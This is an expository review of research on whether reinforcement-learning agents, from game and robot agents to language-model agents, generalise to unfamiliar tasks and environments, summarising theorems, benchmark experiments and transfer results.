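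$$J_{\text{epistemic}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\big[J_M(\pi)\big]$$

The best policy for an unfamiliar environment is the best policy for a partly hidden one, even if the environment is fully visible. This holds only if the true environment comes from the distribution the agent started with.

The difference shows up in a very small problem. Suppose an agent must keep guessing a label until it is right, and its training leaves label A with probability 0.6 and label B with probability 0.4. If it always guesses A, it finishes at once in 60% of cases and never finishes in the other 40%. An agent without memory can do better by guessing at random. If it guesses A with probability $q$, the expected number of guesses is

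$$\frac{0.6}{q} + \frac{0.4}{1-q}$$

The average number of guesses is lowest when the guessing probabilities are proportional to the square roots of 0.6 and 0.4, which gives $q \approx 0.55$ and an average of $(\sqrt{0.6}+\sqrt{0.4})^2 \approx 1.98$ guesses. An agent that remembers its wrong guesses tries A and then B, and needs only $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 2 = 1.4$ guesses on average.

Once an agent has learned the labels of its training examples, its first guess on them is always right, so it never practises ruling out wrong labels. Ghosh and colleagues saw this when they trained a standard agent on 10,000 pictures of clothing. When it got a new picture wrong, it repeated the same wrong label until time ran out. An agent that ruled out labels as it went had the same training score but did better on new pictures.

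It also isn't enough for a policy to be right in nearly every possible environment, because its losses in the rest can outweigh its gains. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 per step in 99% of the environments that fit the training data and −199 per step in the other 1%. Always taking it averages −1 per step, which is worse than the −0.5 from choosing at random between it and doing nothing.

Another of their constructions has two switches. One earns 1 and the other loses 2, but the agent doesn't know which is which. Doing nothing isn't the best action under either possible arrangement, but it is the best choice for an agent without memory, because each switch averages −0.5 across the two. An agent that can remember its rewards should press one switch, at an expected loss of 0.5, to learn which one earns 1, then press that one for the rest of the episode.

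Exploration of this kind is rewarded in training only if the agent is still uncertain, and repeating the same tasks removes that uncertainty. A constant supply of new environments keeps the agent uncertain, and systems that generate their own environments try to provide that supply. If every episode uses a new environment, the training score measures performance on unseen environments. This is a good mathematical reason to expect the weak form of the claim to hold for environments like those in training. Language models also keep the history of an attempt in their context, so they have the memory that elimination requires.

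As a remedy, Ghosh and colleagues trained four policies on different resamplings of 200 Procgen levels, penalised disagreement between them, and combined them. The combined policy clearly beat a standard method on three of four games and matched it on the fourth.

### What a competent agent must have learned

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) proves that any agent that succeeds at many goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment.

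Their theorem concerns a single environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its rules don't change, the agent sees the full state, and every state is reachable from every other. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences, and $n$ is its depth. The agent must be competent at all of these goals, meaning that its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Let $P_{ss'}(a)$ be the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Anyone who can watch the agent's choices can then compute an estimate $\hat P_{ss'}(a)$ with

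$$\big|\hat P_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\,(1-P_{ss'}(a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof works by offering the agent bets. The agent has to try action $a$ in state $s$ many times, and its first move commits it to betting that it will land in $s'$ either at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times. As $k$ rises, a competent agent switches sides near the true average number of landings. If it switches at around 30 out of 100 tries, the probability of landing in $s'$ must be around 0.3.

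With a true probability of 0.3 and $\delta = 0.1$, the bound on the error is 0.069 at a depth of 100 and 0.007 at a depth of 10,000. But for an event with a probability of 0.001, the bound at depth 100 is 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself. An agent can therefore be very competent and have almost no information about rare events, which is a problem if the unforeseen situations we care about are accidents. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent whose goals extend only to the next step can be optimal even if its choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities.

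They tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but they could still recover a fairly accurate model from it. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of the state, provided $\delta$ is below one half. The extension fails if the goals are about what the agent observes rather than the true state. For example, if every state looks the same, an agent can satisfy any goal about its observations without learning the environment's underlying rules.

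This result is encouraging for new tasks in a known environment. An accurate model of the environment is enough in principle to plan for any goal, and Richens and colleagues' proof uses only a small set of simple goals. Learning a few well-chosen tasks might therefore teach an agent enough for all the others. But the theorem assumes a competent agent and doesn't show that varied training produces one. It also doesn't show that the agent can plan with the information about the environment contained in its policy.

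The theorem doesn't extend to environments with different dynamics because it recovers a model of only one environment's transitions. If the rules change, the agent's model still describes the old ones. Counting the rules as part of the state would combine all environments into one, but it would break the condition that every state is reachable from every other, since no action takes the agent from one set of rules to another. The theorem would also have to assume that the agent is competent at goals under the new rules, which is what needs to be shown.

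Richens and colleagues argue that coping with changed dynamics takes strictly more knowledge than reaching goals in an unchanged environment. Suppose a machine's temperature and the reading on its gauge always change together. An agent can predict both and reach any goal without knowing that the temperature changes the reading rather than the reverse, but it needs to know this if someone fits a faulty gauge. An earlier theorem they cite shows that an agent able to adapt to enough such changes must have learned a causal model. Adding more goals in the same environment can't guarantee that the agent learns a causal model, which gives some support to the view of Zhang, Kong and colleagues that agents need practice with changed rules.

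### Novelty that the formal models leave out

All the guarantees above assume that somebody can write down the possible environments. *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson et al., 2025) argues that this assumption excludes the kind of novelty that matters most in the real world. It draws on the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk, which can be given a probability, and uncertainty, which can't. For example, before anyone had the idea of a wheel, nobody could have estimated the chance that someone would invent one.

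The usual definitions of reinforcement learning do not allow for tasks no human has seen. They assume that the world is the same after training as during it, and that each episode is independent of the last. Most also discount later rewards. With a typical discount factor of 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away has a weight of about 0.00004, so a disaster that far away has almost no effect on the agent's choices.

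Meta-learning, which trains an agent to adapt, doesn't satisfy Lehman and colleagues either, because a researcher still chooses the distribution of tasks. After enough training, the optimal agent only has to identify which familiar kind of task it faces and apply a solution it already knows. The objective doesn't require it to learn how to learn. This is a serious problem for the hope that training on thousands of jobs will teach a model to pick up any job, although an agent that can't store every solution might have to learn something more general.

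They also doubt that generalising from known cases is always the right response to novelty. For example, it's sensible not to eat an unfamiliar mushroom even if it looks like several edible ones. Elimination worked well for guessing labels, but using it to decide which mushrooms to eat could be fatal.

Lehman and colleagues cite biological evolution as evidence that something better is possible, because it tries many ways of living and the failures die out. Zebra mussels carried from Europe in ships' ballast tanks spread rapidly through the Great Lakes, an environment far outside their evolutionary experience. But this example makes evolution look more reliable than it is, because we remember the mussels that spread and not the species that arrived and died. Evolution can also continue when most of its variants fail, whereas a company that deploys a million copies of one model depends on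 a single variant. Lehman and colleagues themselves point out that such copies can all fail at once.

The economist Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction, arguing that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. Lehman and colleagues reply that a caveman had no basis for estimating when someone would invent the graphics processor. A more persuasive objection to their position is that an agent can handle situations its designers never foresaw. Language models learn under closed-world assumptions and still do useful work on requests nobody anticipated. Lehman and colleagues accept this and attribute it to interpolation across an enormous range of examples. They cite the fragility of AI agents as evidence of what is missing, but admit that the failures of current models keep changing.

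This reply also has a mathematical version. A prior that favours simple programs gives some probability to every world a program could simulate, including worlds nobody has described. A caveman with this prior would allow for graphics processors even though he had no word for them. No practical agent can compute with such a prior, and it is an empirical question whether neural networks have a similar bias towards the right kind of simplicity. So the critique refutes any claim of guaranteed success in an open world, but it doesn't show that agents trained in closed worlds will fail in open ones.

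Some researchers have tried to put Knight's uncertainty into the mathematics. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes an agent that chooses between two levers and is given only a range for each lever's probability of reward. The range is 0.3 to 0.7 for the first lever and 0.4 to 0.8 for the second, and an adversary may change both probabilities at every step. The agent maximises its worst-case reward, so it pulls the second lever and keeps doing so even if the first gives rewards more often. This is correct if past results don't help predict the next one, but otherwise the agent misses rewards it could have gained by learning from them. The designer also had to supply the ranges, so much of the original objection still applies.

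*MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2014) instead models an agent that doesn't know all the actions available to it and has to explore to find more. How well it can learn to act depends on its chance of finding them. An earlier version (2010) proves that no algorithm can guarantee near-optimal reward if there is a fixed chance that it never finds an action it needs. Training can't remove that limit, but it might make an agent more likely to find the actions it needs, for example by encouraging it to read the manual or look through the menus.

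## Experiments in simulated worlds and with robots

In a simulated world, researchers know every task an agent has trained on, so they can be sure that a test task is new. They can also change the variety of the training tasks while keeping everything else the same. Neither is easy with a language model trained on much of the internet.

### How many levels an agent needs

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game in which a program generates each level. The character starts at the far left, and the only reward comes from collecting a coin at the far right. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and tested them on new ones. Every agent practised for 256 million steps, so differences between them came from the number of training levels, not the amount of practice.

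Agents that trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did much worse on new levels than on familiar ones, and the gap was still noticeable at 16,000. The best agents trained on a new level in every episode, about two million in all. A deeper neural network did better on new levels at every training set size.

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the experiment in the 16 games of Procgen and found that closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. In many of the games, adding levels beyond a certain point also raised scores on the training levels, even though a larger training set is usually harder to fit. They attribute this to a natural progression of difficulty in large sets, which lets skills from some levels help with others.

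They also trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, where an agent had to finish each level to reach the next. Researchers had long trained agents on Atari games in a similar way. The agents became competent at the first several levels, but when the levels came in random order, it was clear that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

Each of these agents played one game and faced new levels of that game, the lowest of the four degrees of novelty. The results show that even generalising this far can take thousands of examples when an agent starts with no prior knowledge.

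### New goals in a familiar world

The XLand experiment in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* varied the goals as well as the levels. An XLand task combines a world, a game and a set of other players. A program builds each world by laying out floor tiles and ramps and then adding cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours. A nine-by-nine grid of tiles allows more than $10^{16}$ layouts. Each player has a gadget that can either freeze an object for five seconds or remove an object or player for three seconds.

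The game gives each player a goal, written as a logical formula about simple facts $\phi$, such as "I am holding the purple sphere". A goal can offer several options, and each option can require several facts to be true at once:

$$g = (\phi_1 \wedge \phi_2) \vee (\phi_2 \wedge \phi_3 \wedge \phi_4)$$

Here $\wedge$ means "and" and $\vee$ means "or". An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes, and the player earns one point for every step at which its formula is true. Hide and seek needs only one fact per player, since the seeker scores by seeing the hider and the hider scores by staying out of sight. With about 200 basic facts, the format allows more than $10^{37}$ two-player games. The agent has a first-person view of the world and knows its goal, but it doesn't see its reward, so it has to work out whether it has succeeded.

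Most random tasks are too easy or too hard to teach an agent anything. DeepMind's system therefore tried out each candidate task ten times with the agent and ten times with a policy that acted at random. It used the task for training only if it met three conditions:

- The agent rarely got a high score.
- The agent reliably beat the random policy.
- The random policy did badly.

For example, one possible setting rejects any task on which the agent scores above 450 in any of its ten attempts. While training a population of agents, the system adjusted these thresholds by copying the settings of the better agents.

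Training ran for five generations, and each generation after the first began by imitating the best agent of the one before. In the first two generations, agents earned a reward for reaching a goal, then another for undoing it, which encouraged them to keep changing things. With this reward and the task filter, agents scored at least once on 84% of tasks after 16 billion steps, or just under four days at 50,000 steps per second per agent. Agents trained without either learned nothing useful.

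The final agent had trained on 700,000 games. DeepMind tested it on 11,746 new tasks, made by combining each of 1,678 world-game pairs with seven different co-players. It earned some reward on 95% of the tasks. The rest were impossible for people too, and most of them required the agent to make an opponent hold an object or stand on a particular floor.

But "some reward" is a low bar, because one rewarded step out of 900 is enough. A stricter measure divides the agent's score on each game by that of the best combination of known agents. The final agent's median on this measure was 112%, and its 10th percentile was 82%. After two generations, the figures had been 79% and 23%. So the agent did well on most of the games compared with other agents, but this measure doesn't show how close it came to perfect play.

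DeepMind also wrote 42 tasks by hand, many of which the generator would rarely or never produce. The agent averaged 585 points out of 900. In one task it had to reach a pyramid on a higher floor with no ramp leading up to it, a situation that never arose in training. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the ledge, froze the slab in place and climbed up. It may have been looking for a way up, or it may just have learned to move objects around when stuck.

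The agent failed completely at some of the other tasks. When an object was on the far side of a chasm, the agent fell in and stayed there, because no training world had a place without an exit. It could build one ramp but not several in a row. It also couldn't lure a player that was following it onto the right floor, which would have required experimenting with that player's behaviour.

DeepMind selected some of the handmade tasks and trained the agent on each for another 100 million steps, or about 30 minutes. Its average score rose from 39% to 77% of the maximum, while agents trained from scratch for the same time reached 9%. The original agent also learned to lure the other player. An agent that fails at an unfamiliar task may therefore still have learned things that help it learn the task much faster.

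### New rules within a few attempts

The physics of XLand never changed, so even its strangest games were new tasks in a known environment. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) added rules that differ from task to task. One rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when the two come close together. The agent can't always see the rules, and some destroy objects it needs, so it has to experiment and remember what happened.

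The agent, AdA, gets several attempts at each task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The world resets after every attempt, but the agent keeps its memory. In training it gets between one and six attempts per task, so it can get more reward by using the early ones to learn how the task works. In testing its weights stay fixed, so any improvement comes from memory.

Three parts of the recipe mattered most:

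- **Memory:** AdA uses a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, which can look back directly at earlier moments. A standard recurrent network, which has to compress the past into a running summary, failed to adapt.
- **Choice of tasks:** The system kept an archive of the tasks with the highest estimated regret, meaning the gap between the best achievable score and the agent's own. It counted only the last attempt, so it favoured tasks that the agent still hadn't mastered after practice. Agents trained on randomly chosen tasks did far worse.
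- **A teacher:** Large models spent their first four billion steps partly imitating a smaller trained agent. Without this, a model with 265 million transformer parameters did worse than one with 23 million.

Extra attempts raised AdA's score on more than 80% of 1,000 new tasks from the same generator. In one handmade task, the agent has to hold a black cube that doesn't exist yet. One hidden rule creates the cube and another destroys the ingredients. AdA tried different combinations, sometimes destroying the ingredients, and then repeated the right one more efficiently. By the eighth attempt, it did nearly as well as a version that had trained on the test tasks.

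Bauer and colleagues compared AdA with human players on 30 handmade tasks. Both improved with more attempts, and on most tasks AdA improved at least as quickly as the people. Lag may have lowered the human players' scores. AdA had also practised for 100 billion steps, more than a century of play at normal speed. The comparison therefore shows that an agent with enormous experience of similar tasks can adapt to a new one about as fast as a person, but it does not show that the agent learns as efficiently overall.

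People solved a few tasks that AdA couldn't. One of them required using an object as a tool to move another, which is extremely rare in XLand. AdA also solved some tasks that the people couldn't, probably because those tasks needed very precise control.

As the transformer grew from 6 million to 265 million parameters, performance improved roughly as a power law. The larger size helped more when the agent had more attempts, so it improved adaptation more than first tries.

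To test the effect of variety, the team trained models on either a pool of 200 million tasks (4,000 worlds and 50,000 games) or one of 25 billion (50,000 worlds and 500,000 games). Models of the same size scored higher on new tasks after training on the larger pool, especially on the tasks where they scored lowest. The larger model gained more from the extra variety, which suggests that it had been overfitting the smaller pool. Two pool sizes are too few to show the shape of the relationship between variety and scores, and the team ran each configuration only once.

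AdA partly addresses the worry that meta-learning only teaches an agent to recognise a familiar task and replay a stored solution. The generator can produce at least $10^{40}$ tasks, far too many to store, so AdA must have learned some general way of experimenting. But it practised this in a world where the objects, controls and form of the rules were always the same.

### Changing the body instead of the goal

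Every XLand player moves in the same way, but *Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) varies the machine that the agent controls. In its two-dimensional physics world, a program assembles each level from circles, polygons, joints and thrusters, and the agent might have to drive a car, balance a pole or make a jointed body walk. The goal is always to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching a red one. The agent can see the whole scene, so there are no hidden rules to discover.

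Matthews and colleagues generated tens of millions of levels and trained agents for five billion steps. Many random levels are impossible, so they chose levels by learnability:

$$p(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the agent's current success rate. A level that it solves half the time scores 0.25, one that it solves 90% of the time scores 0.09, and one that it never solves scores zero. They also tried an approach based on estimated regret, like AdA's, but it did no better than choosing levels at random. A good way to pick tasks in one world may therefore be useless in another.

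The agents attempted 74 levels designed by people. Without practicing on them first, they solved most of the small levels and some of the medium ones. Progress on the large levels was slow and uneven, perhaps because a larger share of the complicated random levels was impossible to solve, so the agents learned nothing from them.

Training the general agent further on individual large levels usually worked much better than training a new agent from scratch, though on one level it was slower. The benefit was clearest on a level where a car has to back away from its target to gain enough speed to jump a gap. An agent trained only on this level for a billion steps never reached the target. The general agent reached it about 5% of the time without having seen the level before, which was enough for further training to make it reliable.

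Broad training can therefore give an agent the first few successes it needs to learn from pass-or-fail grading. But Matthews and colleagues found this pattern on only two of the 74 levels, so they call it the exception rather than the rule.

### Robots that start with general knowledge

The agents in XLand and Kinetix began with random weights, whereas AI companies apply reinforcement learning to models that have already learned a lot. Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) studied the second approach in robotics in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*. They started every training run from π0.5, a model that was trained on robot demonstrations and turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. They then increased the number of training tasks and tested the resulting models on tasks outside the training set, all in simulation.

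In the main experiment, a robot arm had to pick up household objects in different rooms. The training sets contained 1, 4, 16, 64 or 144 tasks, and each larger set included the smaller ones. A set of $k^2$ tasks had $k$ objects with $k$ scenes each, so the largest had 12 objects with 12 scenes each. The original model succeeded about 30% of the time on every set, so the sets were about equally difficult. The robot made 20 attempts at each task per round, usually for ten rounds.

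Korniak and colleagues compared three ways of learning from these attempts:

- **Copying successes:** the model trains on its own successful attempts.
- **Choosing among actions:** the model stays the same, but a separate network, called a critic, learns to predict how well each action will turn out. The robot considers 32 possible actions and takes the one that the critic rates highest.
- **Learning from the critic:** the model itself trains to produce actions that the critic rates highly.

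After training on a single task, the robot got worse at picking up unfamiliar objects and improved only modestly, if at all, on familiar objects in new scenes. With more training tasks, the gains from both methods that used a critic began to carry over to new scenes and objects. The best success rates were roughly 88% for new scenes and 68% for new objects, which were 58 and 39 percentage points above the original model. The gains from training the robot to copy successful attempts carried over much less.

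The kind of variety also mattered. Training on one object in 16 scenes barely helped with new objects, while training on eight objects, each in one scene, helped with both new objects and new scenes. Picking up a different object often takes a different grip, whereas a new scene mostly looks different. The results fit the argument of Zhang, Kong and colleagues that an agent learns to cope with a kind of change by practising it.

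Transfer also depended on how similar the objects were. Performance on forks and knives improved once the training set included spatulas, which need a similar grip, but levelled off when later additions were less similar. With the second method, success on wine bottles rose from 24% to 44% when the training set grew to include soap dispensers and salt shakers. With the third method, which did best overall, the success rate on wine bottles rose only from 9% to 12%, well below the original model's. A method can therefore do well on average and still make the model much worse at particular tasks.

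The researchers also tried the first two methods on LIBERO, a set of robot tasks whose goals, movements and layouts differ much more. Training on 64 of these tasks did not improve the robot's performance on 25 others. Copying successes made it substantially worse, while choosing among actions did little harm. Korniak and colleagues say that transfer to arbitrary tasks is unrealistic, citing the hardness result of Malik and colleagues.

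Broad training also did not always make later learning faster. On new tasks, the robot performed better at first with a critic already trained on 64 tasks, but a critic trained from scratch caught up within one round and then overtook it. In XLand and Kinetix, however, broadly trained agents usually kept a large advantage.

### Where more variety stops helping

These experiments are good evidence that variety causes transfer, because transfer increases with the amount of variety. The CoinRun and Procgen results are the clearest, since the total amount of practice stayed the same. In the robot study, practice increased along with variety, from 200 attempts over the whole of training with one task to up to 43,200 with 144 tasks, so some of the improvement may come from extra practice. But extra practice can't explain why training with eight objects helped the robot more with new objects than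 training with eight scenes did, because both sets provided the same number of attempts.

A larger pool of tasks gives an agent more chances to learn a skill that a new task needs, but only if some of the generator's tasks require that skill. If a fraction $f$ of them do, a pool of $N$ tasks contains about $Nf$ chances to learn it. When $f$ is one in ten million, AdA's smaller pool contains about 20 such tasks and its larger pool about 2,500. When $f$ is zero, both pools contain none.

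The failures fit this account. XLand's agent fell into the chasm because its training had no inescapable places, and AdA struggled with a kind of tool-use task that its generator almost never produced. Bauer and colleagues also had people show AdA how to do some tasks. This was remarkably successful in a few cases, but they found that it couldn't make up for what the training tasks had left out.

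New tasks from the same generator can't reveal such gaps, because they have the same omissions as the training tasks. Handmade tests are better, but the generator may be able to produce those too. Matthews and colleagues point out that this is true of all 74 Kinetix test levels. AdA's new rules are also new combinations of the same few shapes, colours and relations. The evidence for the weak form of the claim is therefore strong within a family of related environments, but there is much less evidence for environments with a different kind of rule. LIBERO comes closest to testing a larger jump, and there 64 training tasks weren't enough.

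## Experiments that move language-model agents to new environments

A language model's existing knowledge of shops, kitchens and file systems could help it in an unfamiliar environment, but it also means training in one environment can damage skills the model needs in another.

### Training in one environment, testing in the others

The Meta study by Liu and colleagues shows this damage most clearly. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model, in one of four environments at a time and tested it in the other three. All four describe their states in text. In WebShop, the agent searches a simulated online store for a product that fits a description. In Sokoban, it must push a box across a grid to a target without getting the box stuck. In ALFWorld, it does household chores, such as slicing an apple, and in SciWorld it carries out longer experiments in a simulated laboratory.

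The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so further training could hardly lower its scores there. The researchers therefore prepared two starting models. The "WebShop start" was trained with 20 updates of reinforcement learning in WebShop. The "imitation start" was trained to copy expert demonstrations from SciWorld and the original model's own attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop. Each training run then lasted 150 updates. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three runs, with the score in the training environment in bold.

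| Starting model | Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop start | (no further training) | 25.8 | 34.4 | 12.5 | 3.1 |
| WebShop start | ALFWorld | **73.0** | 15.2 | 14.0 | – |
| WebShop start | WebShop | 10.8 | **58.0** | 12.8 | – |
| WebShop start | Sokoban | 20.5 | 15.0 | **48.5** | – |
| Imitation start | (no further training) | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
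| Imitation start | ALFWorld | **82.5** | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| Imitation start | WebShop | 17.0 | **67.0** | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Imitation start | Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | **49.8** | 13.0 |
| Imitation start | SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | **38.2** |

With the imitation start, training raised the score in the training environment by 20 to 61 points, and all 12 scores in other environments fell. With the WebShop start, four of the six scores in other environments fell, three of them by more than half, and the other two rose by 1.5 points or less.

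This experiment tests agents in environments with new rules, the third degree of novelty. But the model was first trained by imitation on data from every environment except Sokoban, so it had already seen most of the test environments, even though its reinforcement learning didn't include them.

Apart from the usual small penalty on drift, the procedure does nothing to protect skills that other environments need. Earlier practice made some skills harder to lose. After training in Sokoban, the WebShop score fell by 19.4 points with the WebShop start but by only 4.3 points with the imitation start. However, skills outside the imitation data became easier to lose. After training in WebShop, the Sokoban score held steady with the WebShop start but fell from 14.1% to 9.0% with the imitation start.

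### Why a box-pushing puzzle did well

When the model started from imitation training, its scores in the other environments fell by an average of 6.7 points after training in ALFWorld, 4.7 after WebShop, 3.7 after Sokoban and 2.2 after SciWorld. Surprisingly, training in Sokoban cut the SciWorld score from 18.0% to 13.0%, while training in ALFWorld cut it to 10.0%, even though ALFWorld's chores resemble SciWorld's experiments much more than Sokoban's grid puzzles do.

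Liu and colleagues link the order to how much information each state of the training environment contains and how much planning its tasks take. They measure information by the average number of characters in a state's description, and planning by the average number of steps in an attempt, counting every failure as 50 steps, the maximum.

| Environment | Characters per state | Steps per attempt |
|---|---|---|
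| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 |

The two environments that did the least damage score fairly high on both measures, whereas WebShop needs less planning and ALFWorld's descriptions are short. An agent that has to find the relevant facts in a long description and plan many steps ahead may be learning skills that are useful in other environments.

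Four environments are too few to establish this, and the researchers call their evidence indicative. ALFWorld and SciWorld differ by only 1.5 steps on the planning measure, which also depends on how often the starting model fails. Experimenters also partly choose how long a description is. For Sokoban, the researchers listed the coordinates of every wall and object because the model made no real progress with the usual grid of symbols.

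They also checked whether Sokoban did less damage simply because the model had learned less there. Doubling the Sokoban training to 300 updates raised the in-domain gain to 68.4 points. The WebShop score was 36.9%, still well above the 30.5% that followed training in ALFWorld. But Sokoban lost its advantage on SciWorld's laboratory tasks, where the score fell to 9.7%, slightly below the 10.0% that followed ALFWorld.

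### Added distractions and step-by-step thinking

The Meta researchers tested the first property directly by adding irrelevant text to the states in about half of the training attempts. For example, an ALFWorld room might contain a monitor showing a shopping page. The goals, actions and rewards stayed the same.

Of the 15 scores in other environments, 11 were higher than after ordinary training, three were lower and one was the same. The largest relative improvements came with the WebShop start. For example, the model trained in Sokoban scored 24.8% in WebShop, compared with 15.0% after ordinary training. But only one of the 15 scores was higher than the starting model's. After training in WebShop with the imitation start, the ALFWorld score was 25.8%, compared with 17.0% after ordinary training and 21.9% for the starting model.

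So adding distractions is an easy way to reduce the damage. It provides weaker evidence about information richness, because irrelevant text both lengthens the description and gives the agent practice at ignoring things. Zhang and colleagues treat changes to layouts, objects or the presentation of a state as variation within a single environment, because such changes leave its basic rules of interaction intact. By that standard, the distractions gave the agent no practice with new rules.

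Step-by-step thinking had a larger effect. In the main experiments, the model wrote out its reasoning before each action. When Liu and colleagues turned this off in both training and testing, the model sometimes did better in its training environment but usually did worse elsewhere. With the WebShop start and ALFWorld training, turning off reasoning raised the ALFWorld score from 73.0% to 77.0% but lowered the WebShop score from 15.2% to 0.8%. With the imitation start, Sokoban training produced a gain of 60.7 points without reasoning, compared with 35.7 points with it, but the ALFWorld score fell from 20.0% to 9.2%.

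The researchers suggest that a model without written reasoning learns shortcuts that work only in its training environment. The pattern has exceptions, mostly in Sokoban, where models trained in WebShop or SciWorld solved more puzzles without reasoning than with it.

### Small gains in similar experiments

*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, a study from Fudan University and the Chinese company Meituan, uses two of the environments Meta used but finds small average gains where Meta found losses. The researchers trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, in WebShop, ALFWorld, a question-answering environment with search results (SearchQA), a crafting game (TextCraft) and a grid world (BabyAI). Training in one environment raised the average score in the other four by 3.32 points for the smaller model and 3.44 for the larger one.

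Transfer within an environment was far stronger. The 7-billion-parameter model trained only on the easier WebShop tasks, and its score on the harder ones rose from 17.4% to 77.5%.

Although the averages are small, some individual scores changed a lot, in both directions. Training in SearchQA raised the larger model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1. The untrained model had pasted the whole instruction into the store's search bar, while the trained one searched for the key details. Training in BabyAI lowered the larger model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and the researchers found that the agent had come to depend on the list. But BabyAI training raised the smaller model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4, so we can't conclude much from any single pair of environments.

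Training in a second environment didn't reliably make up for a poor first one. An agent trained in TextCraft scored 38.3 in WebShop, but after further training in BabyAI it scored 23.0. The order of training also mattered. An agent trained in BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 15.6 points higher in TextCraft and 10 points higher in ALFWorld than one trained in the reverse order, perhaps because BabyAI gives more feedback and is therefore an easier place to start.

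These results differ most from Meta's in how ALFWorld training affected WebShop scores. The larger Qwen model's score rose from 28.6 to 34.3, while the score of Meta's model, which had just been trained on WebShop, fell from 34.4 to 15.2. Part of that fall may be the loss of a fragile, newly learned skill. The Qwen models had no earlier WebShop training. The base models also differ, and neither study isolates the cause.

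### One simulated company

A much larger model improved on every outside test after training in a single environment. *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes this environment, a simulated seller of computer parts where the agent handles customer support. The environment has 23 tools and more than 2,500 records of customers, orders, products and policies. The researchers work at Surge AI, which sells such environments, so they have a commercial interest in showing that the training transfers.

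GLM 4.6, a model with 357 billion parameters, was trained in a single pass over 1,000 tasks, with 16 attempts at each. Experts had written a checklist for every task. A language model judged the agent's final response against this checklist, and the reward was the share of items satisfied. On 150 held-out tasks, where a pass required satisfying every item, the success rate rose from 25.37% to 36.76%. The held-out tasks were new tasks in a known environment, the second degree of novelty.

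The outside benchmarks come closer to the third degree, because their tools and data differ from Corecraft's:

| Outside benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL, single function calls | 91.5% | 93.5% |
| BFCL, parallel function calls | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| τ²-Bench, retail customer service | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon, long tasks in 32 applications | 18.8% | 25.6% |

The retail benchmark is close to the training job. Toolathlon is a better test of transfer because its 108 tasks include managing servers and grading coursework. The share of its tasks that the model solved in all three runs rose from 9.3% to 17.6%, so the training also made it more reliable. The model also took more steps per task, 33.2 instead of 27.9.

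Mehta and colleagues attribute the gains to the environment's quality, diversity and realism, but they didn't train on a simpler or less realistic version for comparison, so practice with almost any set of tools might have produced similar gains. Still, the result shows that a model can train in one environment without performing worse in others.

### Twelve worlds and a stronger teacher

Most of the improvement in Microsoft's best-known result in this area didn't come from reinforcement learning. In *Echoverse*, Pandya, Gupta and colleagues built working imitations of applications that normally require a login, including email, banking and health records, along with two collections of date pickers and search filters. They then trained a model with 9 billion parameters to imitate 21,009 successful attempts by GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, across these twelve environments. The smaller model's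 average success rate over fourteen sets of tasks rose from 36.5% to 67.1%, compared with 80.7% for GPT-5.4.

Twelve of those sets use the training worlds, so they mostly test the model on new tasks in known environments. The other two contain kinds of date picker and filter panel that never appeared in training. The success rate rose from 34.0% to 52.0% on the new date pickers and from 62.8% to 84.1% on the new filter panels. The gains were smaller on two benchmarks that use real websites, from 66.5% to 71.5% on WebVoyager and from 40.5% to 43.4% on Online-Mind2Web.

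Reinforcement learning in five of the worlds then raised the score on 125 held-out tasks from 58.8% to 68.0%. Those tasks come from the same five worlds, so the result concerns the second degree of novelty and provides little evidence of how the agent would perform in unfamiliar software.

Two side experiments used only imitation, but they are relevant to designing environments. In one, Pandya and colleagues compared training on short, self-contained tasks with training on tasks where an early action changes what the agent can do later. On the live recipe site Allrecipes, the original model scored 80%, the one trained on short tasks 75%, and the one trained on dependent steps 85%. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, the scores were 48%, 48% and 65%. With only a few dozen tasks per site, the exact differences are unreliable, but the model trained on dependent steps scored highest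 on both sites, which fits Meta's finding about planning.

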